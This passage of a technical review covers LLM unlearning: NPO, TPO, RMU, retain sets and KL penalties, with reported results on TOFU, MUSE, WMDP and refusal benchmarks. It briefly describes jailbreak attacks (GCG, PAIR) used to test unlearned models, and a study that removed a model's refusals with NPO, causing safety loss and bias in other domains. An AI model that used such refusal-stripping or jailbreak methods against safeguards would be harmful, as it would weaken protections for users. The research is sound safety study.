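FDCU beat the best older method by half a point or less on every model, too little to matter. It did better than CKU after the researchers fine-tuned the models again on part of the forget set. On Llama-3-8B, the refusal rate then dropped to 80.3% for CKU and 91.7% for FDCU. CIR (collapse of irrelevant representations), which removes from each update the directions that harmful and harmless text share, did about as well as FDCU on that model, at 91.5%, and slightly better on Qwen2.5-3B.

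These refusal rates are not comparable with the attack success rates in the other studies, because a harmful answer that opens with an apology counts as a refusal and harmless gibberish does not. FDCU's comparison also leaves out NPO, so it doesn't show whether the two factors would improve on a loss that already limits its own updates.

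## Why can it fail on a particular concept?

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) lowers the probability of the responses in its forget set. A concept such as Harry Potter, or a category of harm such as hate speech, can appear in many responses outside that set, and it shares words and internal features with harmless text. Training against one concept can therefore suppress too little of it, or suppress related material as well. Some tests also do not detect these failures.

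### Responses outside the forget set

The NPO loss contains no term for a response outside the forget set. Such a response changes only because it depends on the same weights. After one small step of plain gradient descent on a listed response $y$ to a prompt $x$, the log-probability of another response $y'$ to a prompt $x'$ changes by roughly

$$-\eta\, W\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x')^\top\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

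Here $\eta$ is the step size and $W$ is NPO's weight, which shrinks as the listed response becomes less likely. The formula also multiplies two gradients, one for each response. If their product is large and positive, the same parameter changes affect both responses, so both become less likely. If it is close to zero, the other response's probability hardly changes. So NPO leaves a reworded instruction about as likely as before if the model uses different parameters to produce it, and makes a harmless answer less likely if the model uses the same ones.

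Unlearning can suppress the responses it targets without removing the behaviour behind them. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues used NPO to make a Qwen model's own refusals less likely. In some runs, the model still refused, but in computer code. When asked whether to walk off the side of an apartment block, it wrote a Python function that returned "False". When asked about putting a fork in a wall socket, it produced a web server's "403 Forbidden" page.

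Unlearning can also remove the wrong part of a sentence. On TOFU, a benchmark of fictional authors, many answers have the form "The full name of the author born in Kuwait City is", followed by a name. Only the name needs to be forgotten, but the loss depends on the probability of the whole sentence. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) found that the ratio of average cross-entropy on the template words to that on the name rose steadily during unlearning, so the model was losing the template faster than the name. They attribute this to repetition, since the questions and answers all share the same phrasing.

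They tested that explanation by having GPT-4o paraphrase the questions so that no single phrasing dominated. The ratio then settled near 1, the model took fewer steps to stop giving the names, and its average score on the authors it was meant to remember rose from 0.16 to 0.31. This is good evidence, because they changed the supposed cause and the effect went away. The harmful answers used in safety training also share stock openings such as "Here's a plan", so the same imbalance could arise there, but this is an inference from results on invented biographies.

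A forget set may also leave out facts that follow from the ones it contains. *GONE* (2026) studies unlearning on networks of linked facts and criticises methods such as NPO for treating each fact in isolation. These methods can erase related facts that the model should keep, or fail to erase facts that follow from the erased one in several steps. For example, a model that no longer names a person's birthplace might still name the country where they were born.

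### Harry Potter, Star Wars and Shakespeare

Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, applied NPO to one concept at a time. They tried to make each of three chat models forget Harry Potter, Star Wars or William Shakespeare, using 50 to 80 texts from Wikipedia for each concept. A second version added a KL penalty on roughly 50 questions about other subjects.

They scored the results with ROUGE-L, which finds the longest series of words that a model's answer and the true answer share in the same order, then adjusts for length. It runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical texts. A run succeeded if it scored below 0.10 on the forget set and kept at least 80% of the original model's score on the retain set. The table shows the forget-set scores. RMU is the method that disrupts a model's internal activations.

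| Model | Concept | Untouched | NPO | NPO with KL penalty | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | Harry Potter | 0.131 | 0.127 | 0.098 (pass) | 0.131 |
| | Star Wars | 0.152 | 0.108 | 0.105 | 0.143 |
| | Shakespeare | 0.090 | 0.092 (pass) | 0.091 (pass) | 0.100 (pass) |
| Llama-3-8B | Harry Potter | 0.062 | 0.112 | 0.178 | 0.063 (pass) |
| | Star Wars | 0.113 | 0.167 | 0.208 | 0.123 |
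| | Shakespeare | 0.068 | 0.096 (pass) | 0.121 | 0.072 (pass) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Harry Potter | 0.106 | 0.198 | 0.349 | no result |
| | Star Wars | 0.098 | 0.189 | 0.167 | 0.093 (pass) |
| | Shakespeare | 0.080 | 0.105 | 0.145 | 0.082 (pass) |

NPO passed in only two of nine runs, both on Shakespeare. With the KL penalty, it also passed twice, on Harry Potter and Shakespeare in Llama-2.

These failures are less clear when compared with the scores of the untouched models. Five of those nine scores were already below the 0.10 threshold, so a developer who did nothing would have had more passes than NPO. RMU passed in exactly those five cases, and its scores had barely moved. NPO passed in four cases, but overlap fell in only one of them, from 0.131 to 0.098 on Harry Potter. In the other three, overlap rose but stayed under the threshold.

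Overlap rose in seven of the nine runs with NPO, and in seven of the nine with the KL penalty. A loss that makes this text less likely should not raise overlap so consistently. NPO's gradient fades early on long responses, which could explain small changes but not increases. The cause may be a mistake in the loss, which Peleg and colleagues print with the probability ratio raised to the power $-\beta$ instead of the standard $\beta$. Minimising the printed version would make the forget-set text more likely. The sign may be only a misprint, but the same error in the code would explain the rising overlap.

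Changes in the length or style of the answers could also have raised the scores, because ROUGE-L measures wording and not knowledge. In its usual form, the score is

$$\frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

where $P$ is the shared words as a fraction of the model's answer and $R$ is the same for the true answer. Suppose the true answer is "J. K. Rowling" and a model gives all three words in a chatty reply of 60 words. Then $P$ is 0.05, $R$ is 1 and the score is 0.095, which counts as forgotten. If the true answer is "Harry was born on 31 July 1980" and the model says "Harry was born on 12 May 1978", the score is 0.57, although the date is wrong. NPO is known for fluent answers with altered facts, so this second kind of error may penalise it more than other methods.

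Gradient ascent scored exactly 0.000 in all nine runs and passed every one. A model that had cleanly forgotten Shakespeare would still score slightly above zero, because its answers would share an occasional "the" or "was" with the true ones. A score of zero is more consistent with empty or garbled output, which gradient ascent often produces. A second test gave a similar result. The researchers pushed each model's internal state towards the concept, sampled 500 short completions per question and recorded how often words from the true answer appeared. The average was between 0.26 and 0.44 for the untouched models and 0.000 for all nine trained with gradient ascent. Every run did meet the condition on the retain set, which is some evidence against broad damage, but the paper gives only the pass marks and not the retain scores. The questions in that set are on unrelated subjects, so they would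 not show damage to the model's knowledge of other fantasy novels or other playwrights.

The study therefore provides little evidence on whether NPO can remove a concept. A useful test would need questions that the model answers well before unlearning, a check of whether its answers are factually correct, and questions about closely related subjects.

### Harms with no fixed form

A category of harm is usually broader than a single franchise or author. Zhang, Yang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1 on 100 harmful requests with Safe Unlearning, which combines NPO with refusals and retained conversations. The protection spread to many other requests, but unevenly.

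They looked for its limits with AIR-Bench 2024, a benchmark whose 16 risk categories come from regulations and policy documents. They took 15 requests from each category, 240 in total, and attacked the trained model with GCG, an automated search for text that makes a model comply. They then read the cases where it gave a harmful answer. With only 15 requests per category, a single answer changes a category's success rate by almost seven percentage points, so small differences between categories are not meaningful.

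Many of the failures, including most of those in discrimination, child harm and hate speech, involved implicit harm. For example, a request to sort profiles by nationality can produce a biased result that contains no objectionable words. Training on a forget set can hardly penalise such an answer without also penalising sorted lists in general.

In other cases, whether the answer was harmful depended on the context or on a company's policy. This was often true of failures concerning privacy, violence, sexual content and the misuse of equipment. For example, instructions for building a chemical sprayer might be used for gardening or to poison someone. The same text could then belong in both the forget set and the retain set, and training can satisfy both only if something in the prompt distinguishes the two uses. The measured failure rate also depends on what the judge counts as harmful.

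The team had noticed another difficulty in its main experiment. The requests that got past the defence with PAIR, an attack in which a second model rewrites the prompt, were often open-ended, such as a request for a post calling disabled people a burden on the economy. To show why such requests are hard to defend against, the researchers sampled two harmful answers to each of two requests. Both sets of instructions for a pipe bomb used much the same materials and steps. But the two articles claiming that the death toll of the Armenian genocide was inflated shared little beyond their conclusion. One questioned the survivors' testimony, while the other attributed deaths to disease and war.

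Making one such article unlikely may therefore have little effect on the others, whereas bomb instructions have to describe a device that works, so there are fewer alternatives. This explanation is plausible, but it comes from reading examples. The researchers did not measure how similar the answers in each category were, or train on the difficult categories to see whether they remained difficult. The forget set came from a different benchmark, HarmBench, so some failures may be due to a shortage of relevant examples.

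For well-defined procedures, Safe Unlearning left neighbouring knowledge largely intact. GPT-4o wrote 100 harmless questions that drew on the same knowledge as the harmful answers. After unlearning, Llama-3.1 gave detailed and useful replies to 97% of them, and Mistral to 99%. For example, Llama could still explain the legal uses of a VPN after unlearning how to hide illegal downloads with one. However, these questions were plainly innocent, and the researchers call for a more systematic study.

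### When the effect spreads to other domains

Unlearning that spreads to responses outside the forget set is useful when the target is harmful answers in general, but it is a problem when a developer wants to change only one domain.

Mushtaq and colleagues encountered this fault when they used NPO to remove refusals, the opposite of its use in safety training. Some legitimate products, such as a medical assistant that gives advice, need a model to answer questions that a general chatbot should refuse. The researchers therefore used a model's refusals in one domain as the forget set and checked whether it still refused in others.

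When the target was cybersecurity, the refusal rate for cybersecurity requests fell from 67% to 6% on Mistral-7B and from 93% to 10% on Qwen2.5-7B. Refusal rates fell less in other domains. On Mistral, the rate for physical safety fell from 94% to 64%, but no other domain lost more than about six points. On Qwen, the largest loss outside cybersecurity was ten points.

Targeting physical safety had much wider effects. The table shows refusal rates in per cent before training, after NPO, and after NPO combined with retained examples. For bias and toxicity, it shows the percentage of answers free of biased or toxic content.

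| Domain | Mistral, before | NPO | NPO with retained examples | Qwen, before | NPO | NPO with retained examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical safety (target) | 94.0 | 36.6 | 40.9 | 98.0 | 18.3 | 16.1 |
| Cybersecurity | 67.0 | 10.0 | 69.5 | 93.0 | 13.0 | 55.0 |
| Bias | 96.5 | 39.5 | 56.5 | 100.0 | 62.0 | 70.0 |
| Toxicity | 100.0 | 96.5 | 94.0 | 100.0 | 71.0 | 83.0 |
| Medical and legal | 45.8 | 16.7 | 26.0 | 41.7 | 33.3 | 37.5 |
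| Privacy | 28.0 | 9.5 | 18.0 | 32.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| Sensitive content | 22.8 | 16.7 | 33.3 | 35.0 | 7.0 | 12.3 |

On Mistral, refusals about cybersecurity fell by 57 points, about as much as in the domain the researchers had targeted. Training also changed the content of answers. When asked whether a Buddhist friend or a Muslim friend was a religious extremist, the original Qwen model declined to label either. After NPO on physical safety, it leaned towards the Muslim friend. Scores on MMLU, the multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell by no more than 1.5 points in any of these runs, so they did not reveal the changes. The researchers had also used a small sample of MMLU to decide when to stop training.

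They suspected that the domains overlap inside the model. To check, they took the activations for 200 prompts from a domain in the fifth layer, where earlier research suggests that a model begins computing whether to refuse. They extracted the main direction in these activations and compared it with the activations for prompts from the other domains. In Mistral, the cybersecurity direction most resembled the activations for physical safety prompts, and the physical safety direction resembled those for every other domain, which matched the pattern of the damage.

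The match is suggestive, but it comes from two targets in one model. The researchers did not vary the overlap to see whether the damage changed, so they have shown only a correlation. Shared wording may also contribute. Models tend to refuse in similar phrases whatever the subject, so a list of refusals about physical safety may contain sentences that the model also uses elsewhere. But shared wording would affect refusals about cybersecurity too, so it does not explain why one target caused so much more damage than the other.

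Training on a retain set with a cross-entropy loss repaired part of the damage. The set contained refusals from the other domains and some ordinary instructions. On Mistral, refusals about cybersecurity recovered fully, but the bias score regained less than a third of what it had lost. On Qwen, cybersecurity regained about half of its loss, and privacy did not recover at all. The target domain kept nearly all of its change.

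Ordinary fine-tuning on harmful answers caused damage across domains similar to NPO's, but the same retained examples repaired more of it. They brought the bias score back to 96% on Mistral and 85% on Qwen, compared with 57% and 70% for NPO. The protection a retain set gives therefore depends partly on the loss it has to counteract.

Some of this damage may be unavoidable. In *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026) studied text-to-image models, where a developer might want to remove horses but keep donkeys. They represented each concept as a region of the model's activations and proved that if two regions overlap, any method that removes one concept so robustly that indirect prompts cannot bring it back must do a minimum amount of damage to the other. This minimum grows in proportion to the overlap.

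None of the 13 tested methods combined strong removal with strong protection of neighbouring concepts. STEREO stopped almost all indirect prompts from producing the target concept, but the model then generated neighbouring concepts less than a quarter as often as before. Methods that made sparse changes while the model was running protected the neighbours, but the model still generated the target. The theorem concerns image models, so applying it to language models is an extrapolation. But it fits the results for refusals, and it suggests that better losses cannot solve the whole problem.

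### Penalising only the words that matter

If most words in a forget set are harmless, one remedy is to leave the harmless words out of the unlearning loss. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (Zhou, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) divides each response into *unwanted words*, which carry the private or copyrighted information, and *general words*. In "Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, Kuwait", only the place is unwanted.

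ChatGPT can make the division by reading the question and answer and picking out the unwanted words. Alternatively, a small language model called DistilBERT can try to guess each word while it is hidden. Any word it guesses correctly counts as general, since anyone could have predicted it. The second method is cheaper but cruder, and in the example it also marks the author's name as unwanted.

The loss, targeted preference optimisation (TPO), treats the two groups differently. Write $\hat{y}$ for the unwanted words, $\bar{y}$ for the general words and $z_i$ for the model's score for an unwanted token before it converts scores into probabilities. Then

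$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|\hat{y}|}\sum_i \left(z_i^{\text{ref}} - z_i\right)\right) + \log \pi_\theta(\bar{y} \mid x)\right]$$

The first part lowers the scores of the unwanted tokens relative to the reference model. The second is ordinary fine-tuning on the general words, which keeps them likely.

Working with scores instead of probabilities affects what replaces the unwanted word. NPO lowers the token's score but also raises the scores of other tokens, especially the most likely ones. TPO lowers only the target's score, so the relative probabilities of the other tokens stay the same. In the earlier example, a harmful answer had a probability of 0.60, a reworded version 0.30 and a refusal 0.10. If only the harmful answer's score falls, the refusal's probability rises towards 0.25, whereas under gradient ascent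 it ended where it started. The reworded version would still be three times as likely as the refusal, so TPO would need a separate refusal term in safety work.

Zhou and colleagues tested their explanation by building up the method in steps. When Llama-2-7B unlearned 5% of the TOFU authors with plain NPO, its utility fell from 0.76 to 0.11. Limiting NPO to the unwanted words helped little, as utility still fell by 74%. Cross-entropy on the general words rose even though the loss no longer included them, so the damage was spreading through shared weights. Adding the term that protects general words kept their cross-entropy low and made utility fall more slowly. Replacing NPO with the loss on scores prevented most of the remaining drop.

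With the full method, the researchers report near-perfect forgetting, with utility above 85% when the model had to forget 1% or 5% of the authors and 70% when it had to forget 10%. The utility percentages are presumably relative to the original model. The comparison with NPO overstates TPO's advantage for two reasons. None of these runs used a retain set, but NPO kept utility at 0.57 with one in an earlier study of the same task. The extended version of *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) also shows that the researchers tuned $\beta$ for TPO on each task but left it at 0.1 for NPO.

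All the methods below used a retain loss on MUSE, a benchmark that uses real news articles and the Harry Potter books. The scores measure how much of the knowledge to be forgotten, and how much of the knowledge to be kept, remained in the model's answers.

| Method | News, to forget | News, to keep | Harry Potter, to forget | Harry Potter, to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.7 | 54.6 | 45.9 | 69.4 |
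| Retrained model | 31.7 | 55.3 | 30.1 | 69.0 |
| NPO | 45.0 | 42.4 | 0.0 | 10.6 |
| SimNPO | 53.0 | 45.8 | 1.6 | 52.7 |
| TPO | 54.7 | 43.7 | 3.8 | 42.1 |

TPO was not the best method on either set by these measures. On the news articles, it removed less of the target knowledge than NPO and kept about as much of the rest. On the books, it kept far more than NPO but less than SimNPO, the variant without a reference model, which also removed slightly more of the target knowledge. TPO did best on a privacy test, where its result was closest to the retrained model's. All three methods overshot on the books, pushing the score on questions about them below 4, while a model trained without the books still scores 30.

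Researchers disagree about how to find the words that matter. *Not Every Token Needs Forgetting* (2025) trains additional models to select them. *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026) uses entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. It objects to weighting tokens by the model's confidence, because a model can be confident about a word that carries no information, and to selecting them by part of speech, because that ignores context.

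Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Unlearning What Matters*, combine entropy with a more direct test. They hide the nouns in the question and measure how much the probability of each answer token changes. This should make a name much harder to predict but barely affect a word such as "was". They apply NPO or another unlearning loss only to the highest-scoring tokens, or give those tokens more weight. On TOFU and WMDP, the benchmark of hazardous knowledge, they report consistent gains in both forgetting and utility over versions that treat all tokens alike.

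The theoretical argument that training on the important tokens leaves the others unaffected rests on a strong assumption. It assumes that the gradients of the important tokens lie, on average, in one set of directions, and that the gradients of all other tokens lie at right angles to it. But in the TPO experiments, training harmed some general words even though the loss excluded them, which suggests that the gradients in real models are not so cleanly separated.

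The gains on WMDP may not carry over to harmful responses, because a single term often decides the answer to a multiple-choice question. Zhou and colleagues describe TPO as a tool for privacy and copyright, and treat the removal of hazardous knowledge as a different problem. A method can single out the name or date in a private fact. In instructions for a weapon, the danger may lie in the order and combination of ordinary words, and a biased ranking may be harmful even if no particular word in it is.

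## How do retain sets and KL penalties protect general knowledge?

Unlearning damages general knowledge because the weights that produce a harmful response also produce harmless text. A retain term limits the damage by adding a second loss, which training computes on examples that should stay as they are:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

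The forget loss can be gradient ascent, NPO or a related loss, and λ is a weight the developer chooses. A retain term usually protects scores on general tests, but it often weakens the unlearning. The trade-off is better or worse depending on what the term measures and which examples it covers.

### Three retain terms

Zhang and colleagues, who introduced NPO, describe two terms that act on the model's outputs. One is cross-entropy on given answers, and the other is a KL penalty that compares the trained model's next-token probabilities with the reference model's:

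$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} = -\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right], \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\left[D(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x))\right]$$

The difference between the two retain terms is clear when the reference model is wrong. For example, the reference model might complete "The capital of Australia is" with Sydney 70% of the time, while unlearning something else has disturbed the probabilities of the model being trained. The retained example gives the correct answer, Canberra. The last two rows of the table show how strongly a training step on each retain term would raise or lower the scores of the three cities.

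| | Sydney | Canberra | Melbourne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Model during unlearning | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Push from cross-entropy | −0.50 | +0.70 | −0.20 |
| Push from KL penalty | +0.21 | −0.09 | −0.12 |

If the original model gets a country's capital wrong, cross-entropy on a retain set containing the right answer trains the model to correct the mistake, whereas a KL penalty pulls it back towards the original model's wrong answer. The KL penalty also restores the relative probabilities of the alternatives. Its gradient is zero at the start of training, when the model being trained is identical to the original. Cross-entropy has a nonzero gradient from the first step unless the model is already certain of the given answer, so it can change the model's knowledge or style before unlearning has done any harm.

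Cross-entropy on a retain set and a KL penalty are more similar when the reference model writes the retained answers. Averaged over many such answers, the cross-entropy differs from the KL divergence D(reference || trained) only by a constant. Tang and Khanna used a retain set of this kind against deception. A KL penalty doesn't need correct answers, but it does need the reference model's probabilities at every position in the text.

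RMU and Circuit Breaker use a third kind of term, which matches internal activations. If $h_\theta(x)$ is the vector that the trained model computes for a piece of retained text at some layer, a typical version is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{act}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\left[\lVert h_\theta(x) - h_{\text{ref}}(x)\rVert^2\right]$$

If the activations at a layer exactly match the original model's and the later layers have not changed, the output must match too. When the match is imperfect, the activation-matching term penalises a shift that later layers would ignore as heavily as an equal shift that changes the answer, whereas a KL penalty depends only on changes to the model's output distribution.

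### The direction of the divergence

Zhang and colleagues put the trained model first in the KL divergence, while other researchers put the reference model first. The order affects which mistakes add most to the penalty. If the reference model gives two words a probability of 0.5 each, and unlearning shifts them to 0.999 and 0.001, the model has lost a word it used to consider likely. D(trained || reference) is then 0.69 nats, and D(reference || trained) is 2.76. If the shift is instead from 0.999 and 0.001 to 0.5 each, the model has started using a word it used to avoid, and the two values swap.

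Judging by the formulas, D(trained || reference) should be better at preventing strange new output, such as the stray German words that NPO sometimes produced on TOFU, while D(reference || trained) should be better at keeping every answer the model could give before training. The studies below use one direction or the other without comparing them.

On harmful prompts, a KL penalty in either direction would work against safety training, because the reference model answers many of those prompts and the penalty would encourage the trained model to do the same. One early unlearning method instead rewarded divergence from the reference model on the forget set. Zhang and colleagues advise against this. In their TOFU experiments, divergence on the forget set grew sharply under gradient ascent, but under NPO it levelled off at a moderate value and the model's answers stayed fluent.

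Their advice suits a task where a fluent wrong answer counts as success. In safety training, a refusal differs from a harmful answer in nearly every word, so successful training should produce a large divergence on harmful text. Zhao, Cai and colleagues found that the more robust versions of DOOR, their combination of NPO with late refusals, had diverged further from the original model on such text. But a model that produced gibberish would also diverge, so a large divergence does not prove that a model is safe.

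### How much weight the retain term needs

Zhang and colleagues used NPO with a cross-entropy retain loss to train a model to forget 10% of the authors in TOFU, and varied the retain loss's weight, λ, from 0 to 5. Utility rose across the whole range. Forget quality, which measures how closely the model resembles one that never saw those authors, rose until λ reached about 2 and then fell, so there was a trade-off between general ability and forgetting only above that value.

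They argue that the retain loss preserves the form of an answer while NPO changes the facts in it. A model not trained on information about an author also gives well-formed wrong answers about that author, so preserving the form brings the unlearned model closer to it. This is plausible, but it gives no reason to expect a retain term to strengthen safety training, where the aim is to stop the model from answering at all.

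The best weight λ for the retain loss depends on the task. Zhang and colleagues used 5 when the model had to forget half the authors and 12 when it had to forget 90%. Only the relative strength of the forget and retain losses matters much, because the AdamW optimiser cancels changes in their overall scale. With NPO, this balance shifts during training because the gradient of the NPO loss shrinks while λ stays the same.

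*Modeling LLM Unlearning as an Asymmetric Two-Task Learning Problem* argues that tuning λ misses the main difficulty. Call the gradients of the forget and retain losses $g_f$ and $g_r$. If they point in partly opposite directions, each step on the forget loss undoes some of the work of the retain loss, whatever the weights. PCGrad, an older technique for training on several tasks at once, removes the conflicting part. Whenever $g_f^\top g_r$ is negative, it replaces $g_f$ with

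$$g_f - \frac{g_f^\top g_r}{\lVert g_r\rVert^2}\,g_r$$

After this change, a small step no longer raises the retain loss. *Modeling LLM Unlearning as an Asymmetric Two-Task Learning Problem* (2026) tests the idea on WMDP's questions about hazardous biology, using SimNPO. With an ordinary retain loss, the model kept 44.6% of its original MMLU performance. PCGrad raised that to 94.0%, and SAGO, the paper's own method, to 96.0%, with comparable forgetting and no extra data. The guarantee covers only the retained examples, so protection for other knowledge still depends on how well those examples represent what the model knows.

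### What NPO does to general knowledge

Unlearning without a retain term can considerably damage general knowledge. In *Auditing Reasoning-Trace Memorization Claims after Unlearning with Head-Conditioned Canaries*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) taught two reasoning models short biographies of 60 invented authors, then applied NPO to the models' final answers about those authors. The loss they describe has no retain term. As a side check, they asked the models 60 simple questions about capitals, chemical symbols, famous books and basic biology.

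DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B answered 43 of the 60 questions correctly before unlearning, or 72%. It answered 37 correctly after 100 steps, 29 after 400 steps, and 28 after 1,600 steps, or 47%. Some wrong answers contained names from the forget set. For example, the model named one of the invented authors when asked for the largest mammal. The baseline was measured after the model had learned the biographies, so the figures exclude any harm from that earlier training.

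On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the score fell only from 78% to 72%, but NPO had not measurably reduced this model's ability to complete the memorised phrases. Li, Fan and Zhuang were studying how to measure leaks from a model's reasoning, not the best way to run NPO. Their check shows that NPO's fading gradient does not by itself guarantee that simple facts survive.

Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) compared NPO with and without a KL penalty more directly. They tried to remove knowledge of cybersecurity from Zephyr-7B and of Harry Potter from Llama-3.2-3B. Lower scores on the target topic mean better forgetting.

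| Training | Cybersecurity | MMLU | Harry Potter | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.0 | 58.1 | 40.0 | 60.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 33.8 | 48.8 | 0.0 | 24.9 |
| Gradient ascent with KL | 40.4 | 59.8 | 38.3 | 60.2 |
| NPO | 36.9 | 55.3 | 25.2 | 54.8 |
| NPO with KL | 39.6 | 57.1 | 33.6 | 59.5 |

On Harry Potter, the KL penalty prevented more than four fifths of NPO's damage to MMLU scores, but it also reduced forgetting by more than half. On cybersecurity, it prevented about two thirds of the damage and reduced forgetting by a little over a third. With gradient ascent, it prevented all or nearly all of the damage but left very little unlearning.

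The penalty was still a fairly good trade for NPO. Without it, NPO removed 2.6 points of target knowledge for every point of MMLU lost. With it, the figure was 4.4 on cybersecurity and 6.5 on Harry Potter. But stopping NPO earlier might also have improved the ratio, and we can't tell from the table whether adding the KL penalty would preserve more MMLU performance than plain NPO at the same level of forgetting. On the biology questions, NPO removed about one point with or without the penalty, although Fan and colleagues had used NPO to reduce the same kind of score to the level of guessing. The amount of unlearning depends a great deal on how a team sets up the training.

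The activation-matching term made the clearest difference. RMU with retained data cut Zephyr's biology score from 63.7 to 31.9 and left its MMLU score at 57.2, close to the original 58.1. Without retained data, RMU reduced the MMLU score to 25.5, about what random guessing would give on four-option questions.

All these MMLU scores may understate the damage, as they did for Safe Unlearning without its retain term.

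### Cross-entropy against KL

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025) compared the two output-based terms in *RULE* while testing their own method. They used the RWKU benchmark to make Llama-3-8B forget real people, then measured how much knowledge of those people and of closely related subjects remained. The retained examples also came from related subjects.

| Forget loss | Target: no retain term | Target: cross-entropy | Target: KL | Related: no retain term | Related: cross-entropy | Related: KL |
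|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 68.4 | 68.8 | 66.1 | 79.8 | 81.4 | 75.5 |
| NPO | 40.3 | 46.3 | 45.4 | 75.1 | 76.5 | 77.6 |
| SimNPO | 40.1 | 47.0 | 41.5 | 76.5 | 79.5 | 77.1 |

The original model scored 76.9 on the target and 87.6 on related subjects. With NPO, the KL term did better than the cross-entropy term on both measures, but only by about a point. With SimNPO, the cross-entropy term preserved more related knowledge, while the KL term removed more of the target knowledge. Neither term is clearly better, and neither recovered much of the related knowledge that NPO had damaged.

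The retain terms had a far larger effect on how the model wrote. An automated judge scored the readability of its answers about the forgotten people at 40 out of 100 after NPO alone, 90 after NPO with a cross-entropy retain term, and 92 with a KL term. This fits the earlier suggestion that retained data preserves the form of answers. The other forget losses did not show this improvement. Readability stayed below 51 for SimNPO with either retain term, and fell when the researchers added one to gradient ascent.

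The model trained with KL scored closest to the original on three of four tests of general ability, including the test of factual knowledge. Plain NPO raised the factual score from 53.7 to 56.7, while the score was 51.4 with cross-entropy and 54.2 with KL. These differences are small and could be chance, but they are what we would expect from a penalty that limits gains as well as losses.

### Which examples to retain

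Most of the evidence suggests that retaining examples similar to the forget set protects general knowledge better than retaining a random sample of that knowledge. It is less clear which kind of similarity matters.

One option is to build the retain set from examples about subjects related to the forget set. In *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026), which used gradient ascent as the forget loss, replacing such examples with general encyclopaedia text lowered the score on related knowledge from 0.584 to 0.564 with cross-entropy, and from 0.616 to 0.603 with KL. The effect was small but consistent. *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026) also found that examples close in meaning to the forget set worked better than examples typical of the retained data as a whole.

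In *Which Retain Set Matters for LLM Unlearning?*, Chang and Lee (2025) argue for retaining questions with the same sentence structure as those in the forget set. For example, if the forget set asks when one person was born, "When was Donald Trump born?" has the same structure, even though the two people are unrelated. They found that performance dropped most on such questions, more than on questions about related people or subjects. Retaining them protected performance on that kind of question and worked as well as or better than other retain sets on the remaining kinds.

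This fits the finding by Yoon, Hong and colleagues that during unlearning a model loses an answer's template faster than the name inside it, because losing the template worsens the answers to every question that calls for it. The result may therefore depend on the forget set, since Chang and Lee studied the removal of facts about people, which lend themselves to repetitive questions.

In *Standard vs. Modular Sampling*, Bushipaka, Passaro and Cucinotta (2025) later tried to settle which neighbours matter but ran into practical difficulties. They made Llama-3.1-8B forget 20 little-known people. One retain set covered things directly connected with those people, such as their birthplaces, and another covered other people in the same profession. Both also included general knowledge.

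Bushipaka and colleagues found that the retain set about people in the same profession preserved more general ability than the set of direct connections with all three unlearning losses. NPO led to more forgetting with the direct-connections set, and DPO with the profession set. But the profession set was more than twice as large, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the kind of data from that of its amount. The researchers recommend a diverse retain set, although their balanced mixture did no better than sets with one kind of data. They could not build a full set of questions with similar syntax, so they did not test Chang and Lee's main claim.

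Their sampling experiments tested the common practice of pairing each forget example with one retained example in each pass through the data. With 98 forget examples and four passes, this gave only 392 pairs, and the model forgot very little. Cycling through all 1,801 retained examples gave 7,204 pairs and much better forgetting. The number of updates probably explains most of the gap, because one-to-one pairing over 100 passes also worked with DPO. Pairing each person with retained questions about that person's own connections helped DPO further, but improved NPO only slightly.

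Retain sets may need less distinct data than people assume. *RA²* (2026) cut a set of 500 encyclopaedia passages to as few as 25, repeating those that remained to keep the total number of training examples the same. MMLU was 56.6 with all 500 passages, 52.9 with 250 and 56.0 with 25, so it did not fall steadily as the set shrank. On a separate measure of knowledge close to the forgotten material, the 25 passages did better than the full set.

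These choices are all guesses about which examples share weights with the forget set. An example needs protection if a step on the forget loss would change the model's output on it, and similar meaning and similar wording are both indirect signs of that. *GRACE* (2026) uses the gradients themselves to choose both the retained examples and the examples to forget. It reports better results than earlier selection methods when combined with NPO, SimNPO, RMU or gradient ascent with a retain loss. Measuring gradients seems the most principled approach, though it requires more computation than searching for similar sentences.

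### Unlearning without retained data

Retain sets cost time and money to assemble. *CURaTE* (2026) counts 6,594 retained examples across the four benchmarks it uses, and argues that collecting good ones delays the removal of unwanted material after a model's release. Zhang, Jin and colleagues make the more basic objection that nobody can trace which documents gave a large model a particular piece of knowledge, so nobody can say exactly which training data is unaffected.

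Yang and colleagues try to avoid the problem by making the forget loss more selective. Their method, CATNIP, treats each token separately and dispenses with the fixed reference model. If $p$ is the current probability of an unwanted token, CATNIP multiplies that token's gradient by

$$\beta\,\frac{p^\beta}{p^\beta + (1-p)^\beta}$$

before averaging over the response. With β = 1, this is simply $p$, and the method works much like weighted gradient ascent. It will therefore also act strongly on predictable harmless words. Yang and colleagues show an example in which the probability fell mostly on words such as "magical", whereas NPO's reductions were spread over the whole answer.

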